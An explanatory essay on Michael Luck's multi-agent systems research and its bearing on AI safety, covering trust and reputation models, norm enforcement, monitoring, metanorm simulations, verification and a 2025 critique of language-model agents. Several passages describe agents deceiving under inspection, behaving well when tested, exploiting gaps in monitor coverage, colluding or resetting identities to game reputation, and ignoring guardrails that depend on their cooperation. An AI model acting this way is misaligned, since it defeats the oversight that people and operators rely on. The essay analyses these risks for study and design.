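# Michael Luck on multi-agent systems and AI safety

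## Who Michael Luck is and what he has argued

Michael Luck is a British computer scientist who has worked for more than thirty years on multi-agent systems, in which several programs, often with different owners and goals, interact in a shared environment. The subject was an academic speciality for most of that time, but it has become commercial because AI companies now sell "agentic AI", systems that carry out tasks with little supervision and increasingly interact with one another. Much research on AI safety examines whether a single model behaves as its makers intend, while researchers in Luck's field study what keeps order among many programs when nobody controls all of them.

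Luck has not set out his views on AI safety in one long work, so a reader has to piece them together from his interviews and short messages, papers he co-authored, publications of institutions he directed, and what his research implies. Some of these are stronger evidence of his views than others, so the source of each claim matters.

Luck was a lecturer at Warwick and a professor at Southampton before spending 17 years at King's College London, according to the University of Bristol, which also credits him with over 300 papers and 12 books. At King's he headed the Department of Informatics from 2011 to 2013 and was executive dean of natural and mathematical sciences from 2013 to 2020 (University of Sussex, *introducing Professor Michael Luck, Deputy Vice-Chancellor and Provost*, 2023). He was also the founding director of the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and directed a doctoral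 centre in Safe and Trusted AI. He joined Sussex as deputy vice-chancellor on 1 September 2023. In July 2026 Sussex told staff that he would leave for the same post at Bristol, where he was due to start on 30 November (University of Sussex, *Professor Michael Luck leaving Sussex at the end of November*, 2026). Bristol's list of its court for 2026–27 still has him as "incoming". Much of his work since 2013 has been running faculties and universities, which may be why his public remarks on safety are so brief.

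### A bookcase and the vocabulary

In an interview that appeared as ContactEngine's *Understanding multi-agent systems in five minutes*, Luck illustrated the field with the example of moving a bookcase. He would need a second person, and if that person did not want to help, he would have to persuade, negotiate or even threaten. He described the research problem as working out which of the techniques that get people to cooperate are also needed by computers.

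Luck does not take the bookcase example further, but it can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. An agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and acts on its own initiative towards goals. The mover and the helper stand in for agents here, and together they make up a small multi-agent system. If they agree that nobody lets go on the stairs, they have set a norm, which is an obligation, permission or prohibition that agents are able to break and that others may punish them for breaking. A strap tying the helper's hands to the bookcase would not be a norm, because the helper could not choose to let go.

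Trust is the mover's estimate of how likely the helper is to do what he agreed to do. Reputation is the same kind of estimate, but based on reports from others, such as neighbours who have moved furniture with him. If the mover hires a removal firm instead, the firm is an organisation, a lasting structure of roles, duties and authority in which whoever turns up as foreman has the foreman's duties. If five careful pairs of movers meet on one staircase and nobody can get up or down, the jam is emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the group that no member shows alone.

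Verification, the least familiar of these ideas, means proving that every possible behaviour of a modelled system satisfies a stated property. For example, a model might have two places (floor and stairs) and two people, each either holding the bookcase or not, which gives eight states. The three states in which the bookcase is on the stairs and at least one person has let go are dangerous. If the pair can step onto the stairs only when both are holding, and we assume that both keep the norm, a checking program that starts on the floor can reach five states. None of them is dangerous, so the property holds. Without the assumption that both keep the norm, the program finds a counterexample in which both lift, both step onto the stairs, and the helper lets go. The proof therefore covers only a helper who keeps the norm, and whether the actual helper will do so is a question for trust, sanctions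 and so on.

### The 2005 roadmap

*Agent Technology* (Luck, McBurney and colleagues, 2005), a ten-year plan for the whole field, is the earliest and longest work discussed here that carries Luck's name. They wrote it for AgentLink, a research network funded by the European Commission, after eighteen months of consultation with experts, including those from the network's 192 member organisations. Luck was the corresponding editor, but three others edited it with him and many more contributed, so it shows what he was willing to put his name to, but not always what he personally thought.

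The subtitle, "Computing as Interaction", is the thesis. The editors argued that most people understood computing as calculation until the mid-1960s and as information processing afterwards, and that the internet required a third view of computing as communication between programs. Different organisations may own these programs, so their objectives may differ and their preferences may conflict. Luck kept the idea after moving to King's, where he and his co-editor, McBurney, wrote *Computing as Interaction*, a paper on agreement between agents.

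From this picture, the editors sorted the field's techniques into three levels: the single agent, the interaction between agents, and the society or organisation as a whole. This division matters a good deal for AI safety. The editors observed in 2005 that AI had focused mainly on reasoning and learning inside one agent since its beginnings, while research on agents had moved most of its attention to the other two levels. The reason they gave was that systems spanning several companies would not work otherwise; they did not cite safety.

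They argued that collaboration of any kind would succeed only if there was trust, especially where computers act for users or organisations. Securing it would take reputation mechanisms to assess past behaviour, norms backed by sanctions, and electronic contracts to record agreements. They distinguished trust from ordinary computer security, because authentication can establish which program is sending a message but not whether that program will do what it agreed to do. They also wanted designers of agent organisations to assign roles, powers, rights and obligations to agents explicitly, as a basis for controlling access and regulating behaviour where traditional techniques fail.

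A short passage on communication now seems the most relevant in the document. In it, Luck and colleagues wrote that an agent in an open system normally cannot see another agent's code, so it cannot check that the other means what it says. They added that even access to the code would not settle the matter, because a sufficiently clever agent could simulate any desired mental state under inspection. They called the problem "perhaps insurmountable". If they were right, there is a limit to what anyone can learn by examining agents one at a time, which is a reason to regulate what agents observably do.

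The forecast itself had four phases:

| Phase | Who builds the agents | How an agent gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Current (2005) | One team, for one company | The designers put it there |
| Short term | One team, for systems that cross company boundaries | It follows a template that a dominant company or consortium provides |
| Medium term | Different teams, within one field such as electronic procurement | Its observable behaviour conforms to public standards |
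| Long term | Different teams, across many fields | It learns suitable behaviour by taking part |

The last row of the table is relevant to safety because the check on agents before entry disappears in the long term, when the agents are most varied. In the medium term an agent has to meet published requirements, but in the long term it no longer has to prove adherence before entry, and coalitions of agents form and dissolve with no human involved. The editors expected such systems to have properties "both good and bad" that their designers never imagined. They presented this as progress, but they also listed the trade-off between adaptability and predictability as a major challenge, unresolved in theory and in practice.

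The agent systems already working in 2005 were much more limited. The Dutch firm Acklin, for example, had built one that handled claims for cross-border car accidents for three insurers, in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. Each insurer's data had its own agent, which released specified items only to requesters with the right permission. The system cut the time needed to identify a client and claim from six months to two minutes. It is a good example of software that follows explicit permissions across company boundaries, but an easy one, because one firm built all the agents and the three insurers had a common purpose.

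The editors said they were offering "one possible future development path" rather than a forecast, although Luck had told the University of Southampton that an interim version did aim to predict the future of agent technologies. Their adoption model projected that 12% of organisations that develop software would be using agent technologies by 2010, rising towards a ceiling of 35%, and their panel of 23 experts expected mainstream deployment from about 2010. The general direction they described, towards programs from different makers dealing with one another, looks right today, but the technical route does not. The editors described research on programming languages for agents that was mostly logic-based, and they expected learning to become central only in the longer term. But most of today's commercial agents rely on a large language model to make decisions, and such models are built by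 machine learning.

Their chart of technologies moving from hype to acceptance placed norm-based systems and "electronic institutions" (software environments that hold agents to explicit rules) in the trough of disillusionment, without a role in most mainstream business applications. So the field itself reported in 2005 that few businesses used the tools on which Luck's case depends. This leaves his case short of practical evidence, but it does not show that the tools fail, since a company that owns all its agents has little need for norms. At least one expert on the panel thought that agent technology might have to "rebadge itself" if success did not come soon, which roughly describes what has since happened under the name of agentic AI.

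### Guarantees, explanations and liability

Luck gave the bookcase interview more than a decade later, while he was executive dean, so no later than 2020. He mentioned a £1 billion government announcement "last April" that included 1,000 new doctorates in AI. This seems to be the AI Sector Deal of April 2018, which would put the interview in 2018 or early 2019, well before companies began selling language-model agents.

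Luck defined autonomy more strictly than the many people who call a system autonomous if it receives a goal and works out how to achieve it. He said that "for me, autonomy is identifiable through the self-generation of goals". He added that goals emerge when several such entities interact, which led him to ask whether computer systems should have to comply with us or should be able to challenge us, a question he left open.

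Luck's definition of autonomy makes it difficult to assure that a system behaves correctly. Assurance requires a statement of what correct behaviour is, but nobody has written down in advance the goals that a system produces for itself. The more autonomous a system is in Luck's sense, the less there is to check it against, unless the check concerns limits on its conduct, such as norms, rather than its goals. Luck did not draw this connection in the interview, but it is probably the best reason to think that his interests in autonomy and norms belong together.

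Luck said, in ContactEngine's paraphrase, that many multi-agent systems cannot yet give guarantees or explanations of their behaviour, and that people therefore lack confidence in them. He also said that somebody needs to work out where liability for these systems falls. This is hard because a loss can result from the interaction between programs from different makers. If a buyer's program and a seller's program negotiate a contract that ruins the buyer, each maker can blame the other. Luck called for more disciplines to be involved, saying that safety and trust bring in lawyers, ethicists and philosophers, and that "we don't have the answers yet".

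### What "safe" and "trusted" mean

The closest thing to definitions comes from the doctoral centre Luck directed, a joint programme of King's and Imperial College London with funding from UK Research and Innovation, a public body. The wording is the centre's, and Luck may or may not have drafted it.

*UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, an early description from King's College London, defines an AI system as safe when "we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", and as trusted if the average user can have confidence in the system and its decisions. The centre's current website keeps the first definition but tightens the second, replacing "trusted" with "trustworthy" and requiring the user's confidence to be "well-placed". This should rule out a persuasive system that is often wrong, which could have met the earlier definition.

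On this definition, a system's safety depends on what people can show about it. Two identical programs could differ in safety if an engineer could prove something about one but not the other, and a program that never did any harm would not count as safe if nobody could give grounds for expecting that. An engineer certifying a bridge would find this natural. However, "some assurance" is a low bar, and "correctness" assumes that the specification itself is right.

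The centre's preferred route to assurance is symbolic AI, which reasons over explicit statements and rules that people can read. It argues that engineers can verify an explicit model, guarantee solutions that rest on it, and draw explanations from it that users understand. As the staircase example shows, such a guarantee holds only as far as the model accurately represents the situation. That may be good enough for a removal plan, but nobody has an explicit model of the whole of an agent whose decisions come from a large language model.

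Both definitions concern "an AI system" and its user, and neither mentions other agents, although the early description does include the complaint that AI decisions do not always appear to follow social norms and conventions. The point that interaction changes the problem appears instead in an unsigned case study on machine learning in the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), which Luck introduced as director. The case study states that models in the real world will affect each other, "turning their individual decision-making into a multi-agent problem". The passage is about how agents learn and does not discuss safety.

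### Existential risk

Luck's best-known remarks on AI risk date from 2023, some months after ChatGPT's release. Public letters had by then called for a pause in training the largest models, and later for attention to AI as a danger to humanity. In his signed message in the annual report, he acknowledged the letters and the worries of two of the "so-called godfathers of AI", but wrote that for many experts "concerns of existential risk seem always ready to distort a more ...". He saw bias, ethics, regulation, liability and copyright as the pressing matters. He argued the same in Science Gallery London's *A look beneath the hood of AI*, a conversation with the gallery's director, where he spoke of "an awful lot of hype around existential risk" and wanted current problems dealt with "before we even consider" the extreme ones. Around the same time, he told King's College London (2023) that he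 was optimistic about the future and AI's part in it, despite real challenges.

Luck said that other issues deserve attention before the possibility that AI could threaten humanity. He did not rule out that threat or estimate how likely it is.

Circumstances have changed since then. By October 2026, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, could start from the fact that AI companies themselves warn of the existential risks of their technology. The two Oxford professors concluded that the public should demand more from the industry than promises of economic growth, which is closer to Luck's concern with regulation than to an endorsement of the warnings. A company's warning is also weak evidence on its own, because calling its technology enormously dangerous implies that it is enormously powerful. Still, the warnings make it harder to treat existential risk as a distraction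 that outsiders impose on the field.

A better reply starts from Luck's own premises. He holds that autonomous systems generate their own goals, that many multi-agent systems come without guarantees or explanations, and, with his co-editors, that large open systems will have bad properties nobody designed. These premises still hold as the systems grow more capable, and an unexplained goal or unplanned group behaviour can then do more damage, which at some level of capability might be impossible to repair. Someone who accepts the premises needs a further reason to put the extreme cases last. Putting current problems first is sound when the later problem can wait and the work on it can be quick. The second condition looks doubtful, because Luck and his co-editors listed predictability as an open problem in their 2005 roadmap, and he was still reporting missing guarantees more than a decade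 later.

Luck could reply that explanations, liability rules and enforceable limits on what agents may do would help against both biased lending decisions now and worse things later, so a government that attended to his list would not be neglecting the other one. That seems right, and it makes the disagreement smaller than the word "hype" suggests. But it does not cover work that only the extreme cases call for, such as preparing for a system that behaves well under test because it recognises the test. The roadmap mentions a similar case, in which agents simulate a mental state under inspection.

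Luck does not seem to have publicly discussed existential risk since 2023, so his view should be dated to that year. In June 2025 he gave a lecture in Spain titled "Artificial Intelligence: Towards Safety and Trust". According to the abstract, in Universidade de Vigo's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he planned to ask what is new about a technology more than fifty years old, and to suggest a focus on safety and trust "if there is to be wider deployment and adoption". The abstract mentions neither existential risk nor multi-agent systems.

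### The argument, reconstructed

He developed formal models of norms and trust, and in 2025 he co-authored a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that criticised current work on language-model agents. The argument below is a rough reconstruction, in both wording and order, based on this work and the statements above.

1. More and more computing consists of interaction between programs with different owners and different goals. Luck and his co-editors stated this in 2005.
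2. An autonomous agent may decline to cooperate, and may pursue goals that nobody gave it. Luck said this himself, in the bookcase interview.
3. In an open system, no participant can confirm from the inside that another agent means what it says. The 2005 editors stated this too.
4. Groups of agents behave in ways that their designers did not plan, and some of those ways are harmful. This is also in the roadmap.
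5. Therefore good behaviour by each agent, tested alone, does not guarantee good behaviour by the group. This step is inferred from the two before it.
6. Human societies face the same difficulty and manage it with norms, sanctions, reputation, contracts and roles, and engineers can build working versions of these for software. The editors stated the borrowing as a research programme. That it will work for today's agents is an inference.
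7. People should rely on an AI system only where someone can give assurance about its behaviour, and explicit rules and models are what make assurance possible. The doctoral centre's definitions and its case for symbolic AI support this, but "only" is an inference.
8. Therefore safe and trusted AI needs methods for governing interaction as well as methods for making a single model behave. This conclusion is inferred.

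The argument rests mainly on two inferences. The first, that individually sound agents can make an unsound group, is a claim about how systems behave, which experiments can provide evidence about. The second, that norms and reputation will restrain agents built on language models, is a prediction that a technology will work, and in 2005 advocates of that technology listed norm-based systems among the disappointments.

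## Norms, trust and verification in Luck's research

Norms and reputation can restrain software only if someone states them precisely enough for a program to use. Luck has worked on this problem for much of his career, usually with several co-authors. Some of their models are simple enough to work through by hand, and the weaknesses of these models are fairly easy to find.

### Trust as a probability

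Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, described how an agent could decide whom to rely on when some agents break their promises and others lie about them. Luck was one of the four authors. In their model, an agent records each past dealing with a partner as a promise kept or broken. After m kept promises and n broken ones, its trust in the partner is

(m + 1) / (m + n + 2)

A partner that has kept 8 promises and broken 2 therefore scores 9/12, or 0.75. A partner with no record scores 0.5, because the model initially treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

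The formula gives the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible reliability is given the record. The curve narrows as evidence builds up, so the model measures confidence as the share of the area under the curve that lies within a chosen margin of the mean. With a margin of 0.1, the record of 8 kept and 2 broken gives a confidence of 0.58. A record of 74 kept and 24 broken gives the same trust, 0.75, but a confidence of 0.98.

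If its confidence falls below a preset minimum, the agent asks others how many promises the partner has kept and broken with them, and adds their counts to its own. Otherwise it relies on its own experience, since reports take effort to collect and may mislead. Adding up the counts works only if the partner treats everyone alike and the reporters tell the truth. Teacy and his co-authors expected neither, so they had the agent discount each report in three steps:

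1. The agent works out the reliability that the report implies and places it in one of five equal bands. A report of 9 kept and 1 broken implies 0.83, which is in the top band, from 0.8 to 1.
2. It looks back at its own dealings that followed earlier reports from the same source in the same band. Suppose that nine out of ten went well. The agent draws a beta curve for those ten dealings and finds that 68% of it lies in the top band, so it puts the source's accuracy at 0.68.
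3. It moves the report towards "no information" accordingly. The implied reliability drops from 0.83 to 0.73, and the report now counts as about 3.7 promises kept and 0.8 broken.

If only three of the ten dealings had gone well, the accuracy would have been about 0.0002, and the agent would have almost entirely ignored the report. The third step also shrinks large counts more than small ones, so a liar gains little by inventing thousands of dealings.

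Teacy and colleagues tested the model in a simulated market with 101 service providers, whose true reliabilities ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A customer with no experience of the providers estimated each one's reliability from the reports of 20 sources. Some sources were accurate, some added random noise, and some lied by inverting the truth, reporting a reliability of 0.9 as 0.1. The researchers mainly compared the model with the Beta Reputation System, an earlier method that discards reports far from the average. As a baseline, another customer guessed 0.5 every time, which gives an average error of about 0.25.

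When half the sources lied, both methods beat guessing. When all 20 lied, both did worse than guessing, though TRAVOS was less affected. TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the older method whenever there were liars, and it improved as the customer gained experience of the sources, which the older method did not. The older method was slightly more accurate when every source was noisy and the customer had dealt with each fewer than ten times. With half the sources lying and only ten past dealings with each, a customer that combined reports with its own experience did worse for a while than one that used its experience alone. This no longer happened with 20 dealings.

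These liars were the easiest kind to catch because they lied about everyone, every time. The model scores a source's accuracy across all the agents it reports on, so a source could get a good score by describing many strangers honestly and then lie about one accomplice. The model also treats reports as independent, so ten accomplices who report the same invented dealings count as ten witnesses.

A simpler way to cheat is to take a new identity. An agent that has kept 2 promises and broken 8 scores 0.25, but it can return under a new name and score 0.5. The customer would have little confidence in the new score and would ask other agents, but the TRAVOS paper points out that when nobody has dealt with an agent, only those with a reason to lie will offer an opinion. Giving strangers a lower starting score would help, but it would also penalise honest newcomers. A better answer is to make identities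 hard to replace, but this has to be done outside the trust model.

The model assumes that behaviour does not change over time. The authors called this assumption unsafe, and it may be the model's most serious limitation for AI safety. An agent with 98 kept promises and none broken has a score of 0.99. If it then breaks one, its score falls only to 0.98, however much damage that does. The model is therefore good at finding agents that are unreliable at a steady rate, but it offers little protection against an agent that behaves well until it benefits from betrayal.

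### What a norm contains

A trust score helps an agent choose its partners but does not specify their obligations to each other. In *A normative framework for agent-based systems*, López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2006) proposed a single structure for obligations, prohibitions and other social rules. The table shows the structure's seven parts, using the example of a shopping assistant that must not share its user's home address.

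| Part of the norm | Example |
|---|---|
| Normative goals (states to bring about or avoid) | Avoid: the assistant sends the address to an advertiser |
| Addressees | The shopping assistant |
| Beneficiaries | The user |
| Context (when the norm applies) | The assistant holds the address |
| Exceptions | The user has agreed to the transfer |
| Rewards | None |
| Punishments | The marketplace suspends the assistant for a month |

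A norm must specify goals, addressees and context, but its other parts may be empty. This structure doesn't force the assistant to comply. The three authors wanted to model agents that decide for themselves, and they described one strategy, which they called "pressured", in detail. An agent that follows it obeys a norm only if the punishment threatens something it values more than what it would give up by obeying. Suppose the assistant values its place in the marketplace at 8 and an advertiser's fee at 5. It keeps the address private, but it would sell the address for a fee it valued at 9. If the punishment threatens none of its goals, it ignores the norm even when it would give up nothing by obeying.

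The framework therefore gives the job of punishing to "defenders", agents that watch for violations and are themselves subject to a second norm. That norm takes effect when the first is broken, and its goals include carrying out the first norm's punishments. This makes clear who may punish and for what, so that two agents do not both punish an offender for the same violation. But defenders can neglect their duty too, which calls for a third norm to punish them, and then a fourth. López y López and colleagues acknowledged that the chain could be endless and left the designer to decide where to stop.

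### Detecting violations

A punishment deters an agent only if the agent expects to be caught. Modgil, Oren and colleagues, including Luck, argued in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* that enforcement can work by leaving an agent with a net loss when it fails to comply. If an agent gains 3 units of utility from a violation and loses 9 when punished, it benefits on average from breaking the norm whenever the chance of detection is below one in three. Raising the punishment to 30 lowers that threshold to one in ten but also makes every false accusation more harmful.

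The main contribution of Luck's work on electronic contracts is a proposal for who should check that the parties comply. *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution* (Meneguzzi, Miles and colleagues, 2009) applies it to a case from the aerospace industry. The parties to a contract name observers whom they all trust to report accurately what has happened. Separate monitor agents use these reports to work out whether anyone has broken a norm. Only the monitors therefore need to know the norms, and they can rely on the observers for the facts. A party accused of a breach can trace the finding to a report from an observer it had agreed to trust. This division of labour is sensible, but it still depends on the observers being trustworthy.

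Many violations also go unobserved. An observer in the marketplace can see messages sent through it, but the assistant might pass on the address another way, and the user may never find out. Monitoring the whole system is usually too expensive. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, studied where to put monitors on a limited budget when each covers only part of the system. Careful placement makes the gaps in coverage less harmful, but an agent that finds the gaps can commit its violations only there.

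These papers deal less with organisations as such. The norm framework defines three roles: legislators who may change the norms, defenders who punish and "promoters" who hand out rewards. Teacy and his co-authors designed TRAVOS for "virtual organisations", temporary groups of agents that form to do what none could do alone, but its formulas concern pairs of agents. The researchers left information about the group's social structure to future work.

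### Punishing those who fail to punish

Without officials, agents have to punish one another, and since punishing leaves the punisher worse off, each would rather leave it to others. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Axelrod suggested metanorms as a remedy, under which agents also punish those who see a violation and do nothing. Luck and five colleagues tested this remedy in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths et al., 2015).

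In Axelrod's game, each of 20 agents has a boldness and a vengefulness between 0 and 1. Each agent gets four chances per round to break the norm, each with a random probability of being seen, and takes any chance where that probability is below its boldness. The offender gains 3 points for a violation, and every other agent loses 1. An agent that sees the violation punishes the offender with a probability equal to its vengefulness, in which case the offender loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Under the metanorm, a witness that does not punish the offender can be punished too, with the same point losses. After each round, the program copies the high scorers, removes the low scorers and makes a few random changes, or mutations.

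Axelrod ran the game without metanorms five times, for 100 generations each, and the norm took hold only once. With metanorms it took hold reliably. Mahmoud and colleagues reproduced this pattern and then let the game run for a million generations, with several changes to the rules:

| Version of the game | Result over a million rounds |
|---|---|
| No metanorm | The norm collapsed in every run |
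| Metanorm | The norm collapsed in 128 of 1,000 runs |
| Metanorm; weak agents copy a random above-average agent | The norm held in every run |
| The same, but agents can punish a lax witness only if they saw the original violation | The norm collapsed in every run |
| The same restriction, but agents learn from their own results | The norm held in every run |

The collapses came after long periods of good behaviour. When hardly anyone breaks the norm, agents rarely have reason to punish, so mutations can lower their vengefulness without immediate harm. Eventually a mutation produces a bold agent, nobody punishes it, and its strategy spreads through the population because it scores well. A single vengeful agent cannot reverse this, because it would lose points for every agent it punished. Tests that lasted 100 generations did not reveal the problem, so judging a group of agents by a short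 trial may be misleading.

The exact failure rates mean much less, and none of them is a forecast for real systems. An earlier study by Galan and Izquierdo found collapse in nearly 70% of long runs, compared with 13% here. Mahmoud and his co-authors traced the difference to how the program copied agents when all their scores were equal. The mutation rate also had an erratic effect. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% raised the share of runs that collapsed to 40%, but at 0.01% there were no collapses in 1,000 runs.

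The failure in the fourth row of the table is the most realistic, since agents in an open system will often not know what a witness saw. The repair was a form of learning in which each agent keeps separate tallies of what it gained or lost by breaking the norm, by punishing and by failing to punish. If it scores below average, it usually moves its boldness and vengefulness one level up or down. Because the steps are small, one lax agent cannot quickly make the others lax. The agents no longer need to see one another's strategies, although they still need to know the average score.

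In *Establishing Norms with Metanorms over Interaction Topologies* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017), Luck and three of the same colleagues then limited which other agents each agent could see. When 51 agents stood in a ring and each saw only the agent on either side, no norm took hold. Vengefulness rose as agents saw more neighbours, but population size made no difference. The method also failed to establish a norm in any of 1,000 runs on networks of 1,000 agents, where five "hubs" had a vast number of connections and the rest only a few. The hubs saw so many violations that punishing them seriously harmed the hubs, so they punished less, were punished for that, and then began punishing more again.

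The team had more success when agents adjusted their behaviour in proportion to what they had gained or lost. Violations became rare, but vengefulness stayed moderate. In the same paper, the team had not accepted moderate vengefulness as an established norm in the ring. Many commercial systems probably have hubs, such as a marketplace that most agents trade through, so this weaker result may be more relevant. Real agents could also retaliate against a punisher or leave, but the game allows neither.

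### Whose norms

The metanorm game works the same way whatever the norm requires. Mahmoud and colleagues noted that a society with norms is not necessarily better than one without them, and the same mechanism could sustain a price-fixing ring among selling agents. So people need another way to choose the norms, and that choice is difficult even for a single agent if it serves several people.

*Multi-user Norm Consensus* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2024) addresses how to choose norms for agents such as care robots and smart assistants, whose users may have no clear collective preference. The method uses optimisation to find the smallest set of norms that covers as many of the users' preferences as possible. For example, if one flatmate does not want a smart speaker to record in the evening and another does not want it to record guests, a single norm against recording in the living room might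 satisfy both. It would also be easier to check than a long list of individual rules.

The case is harder if a third flatmate wants everything recorded for security. An optimiser can find the set of norms that covers the most preferences, but whether two people's wish for privacy should outweigh one person's wish for security is a moral question, and choosing norms by counting preferences already assumes an answer. The quality of the norms also depends on the quality of the preferences that users provide. But the norms are explicit, so the flatmate who loses out can at least see which rule to object to.

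### What a proof covers and what it costs

Explicit norms also make verification possible. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno wrote their framework in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic, partly because Z comes with verification tools. Suppose a designer models the shopping assistant together with a delivery agent and an advertiser, and wants to prove that the advertiser never gets the user's address if everyone obeys the norms. A checking program would find a sequence of steps in which the assistant gives the address to the delivery agent, as it has to, and the delivery agent sells it. Nobody has broken the norm, because it was addressed only to the assistant. Tests of the assistant alone would not reveal this. The designer can make the delivery agent an addressee too, run the check again and get a proof.

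As with the bookcase, the proof holds only if the model is accurate. If the real delivery agent also sends addresses to a subcontractor that the designer left out of the model, the address can still leak. An error in the formal statement can cause the same problem. López y López and colleagues explain in prose that a norm's context must not overlap with its exceptions, nor its rewards with its punishments. But their printed Z schema has "not equal" signs where it needs equals signs, so it requires both pairs to overlap. A reader can easily spot the slip, but a checking program would use the schema as written.

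The computation needed for verification also grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with ten possible states each have ten billion (10^10) joint states. A program that checks a million states a second would need almost three hours to check them all. With eleven agents it would need more than a day, and with twenty, about three million years. Engineers can reduce the work. If the ten agents are interchangeable, for example, only the number of agents in each state matters, which leaves 92,378 cases. But this shortcut requires the agents to be alike, and the open systems that Luck and his co-editors described in 2005 contain agents from many different makers.

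Even the very simple agents of the metanorm game can combine their strategies in a vast number of ways. Each agent has one of eight levels of boldness and one of eight levels of vengefulness, which gives 64 possible strategies. Twenty agents therefore have more than 10^36 combinations, or more than 10^18 if the agents are interchangeable. This helps to explain why Luck and his colleagues relied on simulation. In million-generation runs, they found failures that Axelrod's short runs had missed, but the runs in which the norm held do not prove that it always will.

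## The 2025 critique of language-model agents

Unlike the agents in these simulations, agents that run on large language models do not have strategies that a researcher can list and count. By 2025 companies were selling many such agents, and Luck and seven other researchers complained that much of the research on them had taken over the vocabulary of multi-agent systems but not the field's principles. They made this complaint in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025), a position paper for NeurIPS. Emanuele and Gabriele La Malfa are joint first authors and Luck is listed sixth, and the paper was written jointly, so readers cannot tell which claims came from him. Three of the authors belong to an Institute for Decentralized AI, so they may have some interest in agents that work without a central controller.

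The group starts from a standard definition of an intelligent agent as reactive (it responds to changes around it), proactive (it takes the initiative) and social (it can cooperate, compete and negotiate with others). They accept that language models are reactive and proactive but deny that the models are social.

### Models trained alone

Companies mostly train language models to answer users, not to interact with other models. La Malfa and colleagues argue that when several models seem to cooperate, a person has usually scripted the cooperation. Prompts give each model a role, and an orchestrator (a central program or model that assigns tasks and collects results) passes one model's output to the next. In some even simpler "multi-agent" systems, several copies of a model answer the same question and a program takes the majority answer, so no copy needs any information about the others.

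The group also holds that models are poor at theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or intends. A model tends to merge everything in its prompt, without separating what it knows from what another agent knows. For example, a shopping assistant that has read its user's maximum price might write to the seller as if the seller had read it too.

La Malfa and colleagues argue that this causes trouble in practice, citing a finding that 37% of failures come from misalignment between agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the figure. It studied seven open-source systems on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Human experts read more than 150 traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did, and sorted the faults into 14 types under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents,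 and checking of results. Three annotators at first agreed only weakly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so they rewrote the definitions until they reached 0.88. A language model then labelled traces on a larger scale, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

The 37% is weaker evidence than it looks. It is a share of all the faults that the annotators labelled, not of failed runs, and one run can contain several faults. In the final version of the study, which covers 1,642 traces, the share is 32.3%. The largest category within it, at 13.2% of all faults, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can also happen to an agent working alone. Without that category, the share is 19.1%. The share also depends on how much the agents communicate, because several of the faults can occur only when they do, as *Ask Your Advisor* (2026)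 points out. *EAIR* (2026) reused the traces but declined to treat the labels as ground truth, because a language model had produced them.

*CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents as teammates, used a stricter rule. It attributed a failure to coordination only when the agents' conversation contained explicit evidence of a breakdown, and otherwise to the code. Human experts agreed with the automatic labels in 48 of 50 cases.

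Coordination faults were therefore common in the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, but their study does not show that training models alone causes them. They attribute the faults to poor organisation of the systems. They point out that human organisations can fail catastrophically even when their members are capable, and they doubt that better models will be enough. This explanation fits Luck's older interest in roles and organisations better than it fits the claim about training. Clearer roles and other design changes improved one simulated software company by 15.6% but did not make it reliable.

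La Malfa and colleagues propose training models on cooperation and competition from the start, with feedback from other models. They consider fine-tuning a finished model for a role insufficient, but offer no experiment that compares the two approaches. They also do not discuss the obvious risk that an agent that has learned to anticipate and influence others may be better at deceiving them.

Their evidence on theory of mind comes largely from 2023, and they acknowledge that some researchers think models already have it. *ToMAS* (September 2026) still described agents that exchange messages successfully but fail to combine what each of them knows. However, its test is built from the traces of Cemri and colleagues, whose systems ran on models such as GPT-4o. *MASIF* (2026), a study of hidden failures, took 1,048 of its 1,828 traces from the same collection. The two later papers are therefore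 not independent confirmation, and they don't show how well the models of late 2026 understand one another.

### Environments made of text

Older research on multi-agent systems describes the environment without assuming much about the agents that will enter it. La Malfa and colleagues argue that designers using language models instead fit the environment to the agents, building it out of text because the agents read text. Robots and conventional programs then have trouble joining in. A long record of events may not fit into a model's prompt, and the model may forget or invent some of them.

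The group classified the environments in 112 papers from a public reading list, all of them benchmarks or evaluations. In most, agents saw only part of the environment, actions had predictable results, and the state changed in discrete steps. The vast majority used text. In its conference slides, the group described this as a heavy bias towards simplified environments. Only some of the results support that, since an agent that sees only part of its environment has a harder task. Designers of benchmarks and evaluations also have good reason to prefer text and repeatable conditions, so commercial systems may look different.

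The remedies are to let agents act on images, sound and other signals without first translating them into text, to keep the state of the environment in structured memory outside the model, and to use structured formats for messages.

### Guardrails and guarantees

The position paper discusses safety in only a few sentences, and the most important of them concern guardrails. An engineer can write a safety mechanism that triggers every time a certain event occurs. But La Malfa and colleagues point out that if the mechanism relies on a language model to respond, nothing guarantees that the model will respond as intended.

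Suppose a marketplace detects that the shopping assistant is about to send its user's address to an advertiser. The marketplace could tell the assistant to stop, but the assistant might not obey. Deleting the message would work regardless of how the assistant responded. Like the strap in the bookcase example, deletion gives a guarantee for messages that pass through the marketplace. The group's objection therefore applies only to guardrails that depend on the agent's choice.

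Norms also depend on the agent's choice, which complicates Luck's wider case. In his earlier framework, a designer who knows what the "pressured" agent values can predict whether it will obey. Nobody has a list of such values for a language model, which may obey a norm that carries no punishment or break one that carries a severe punishment.

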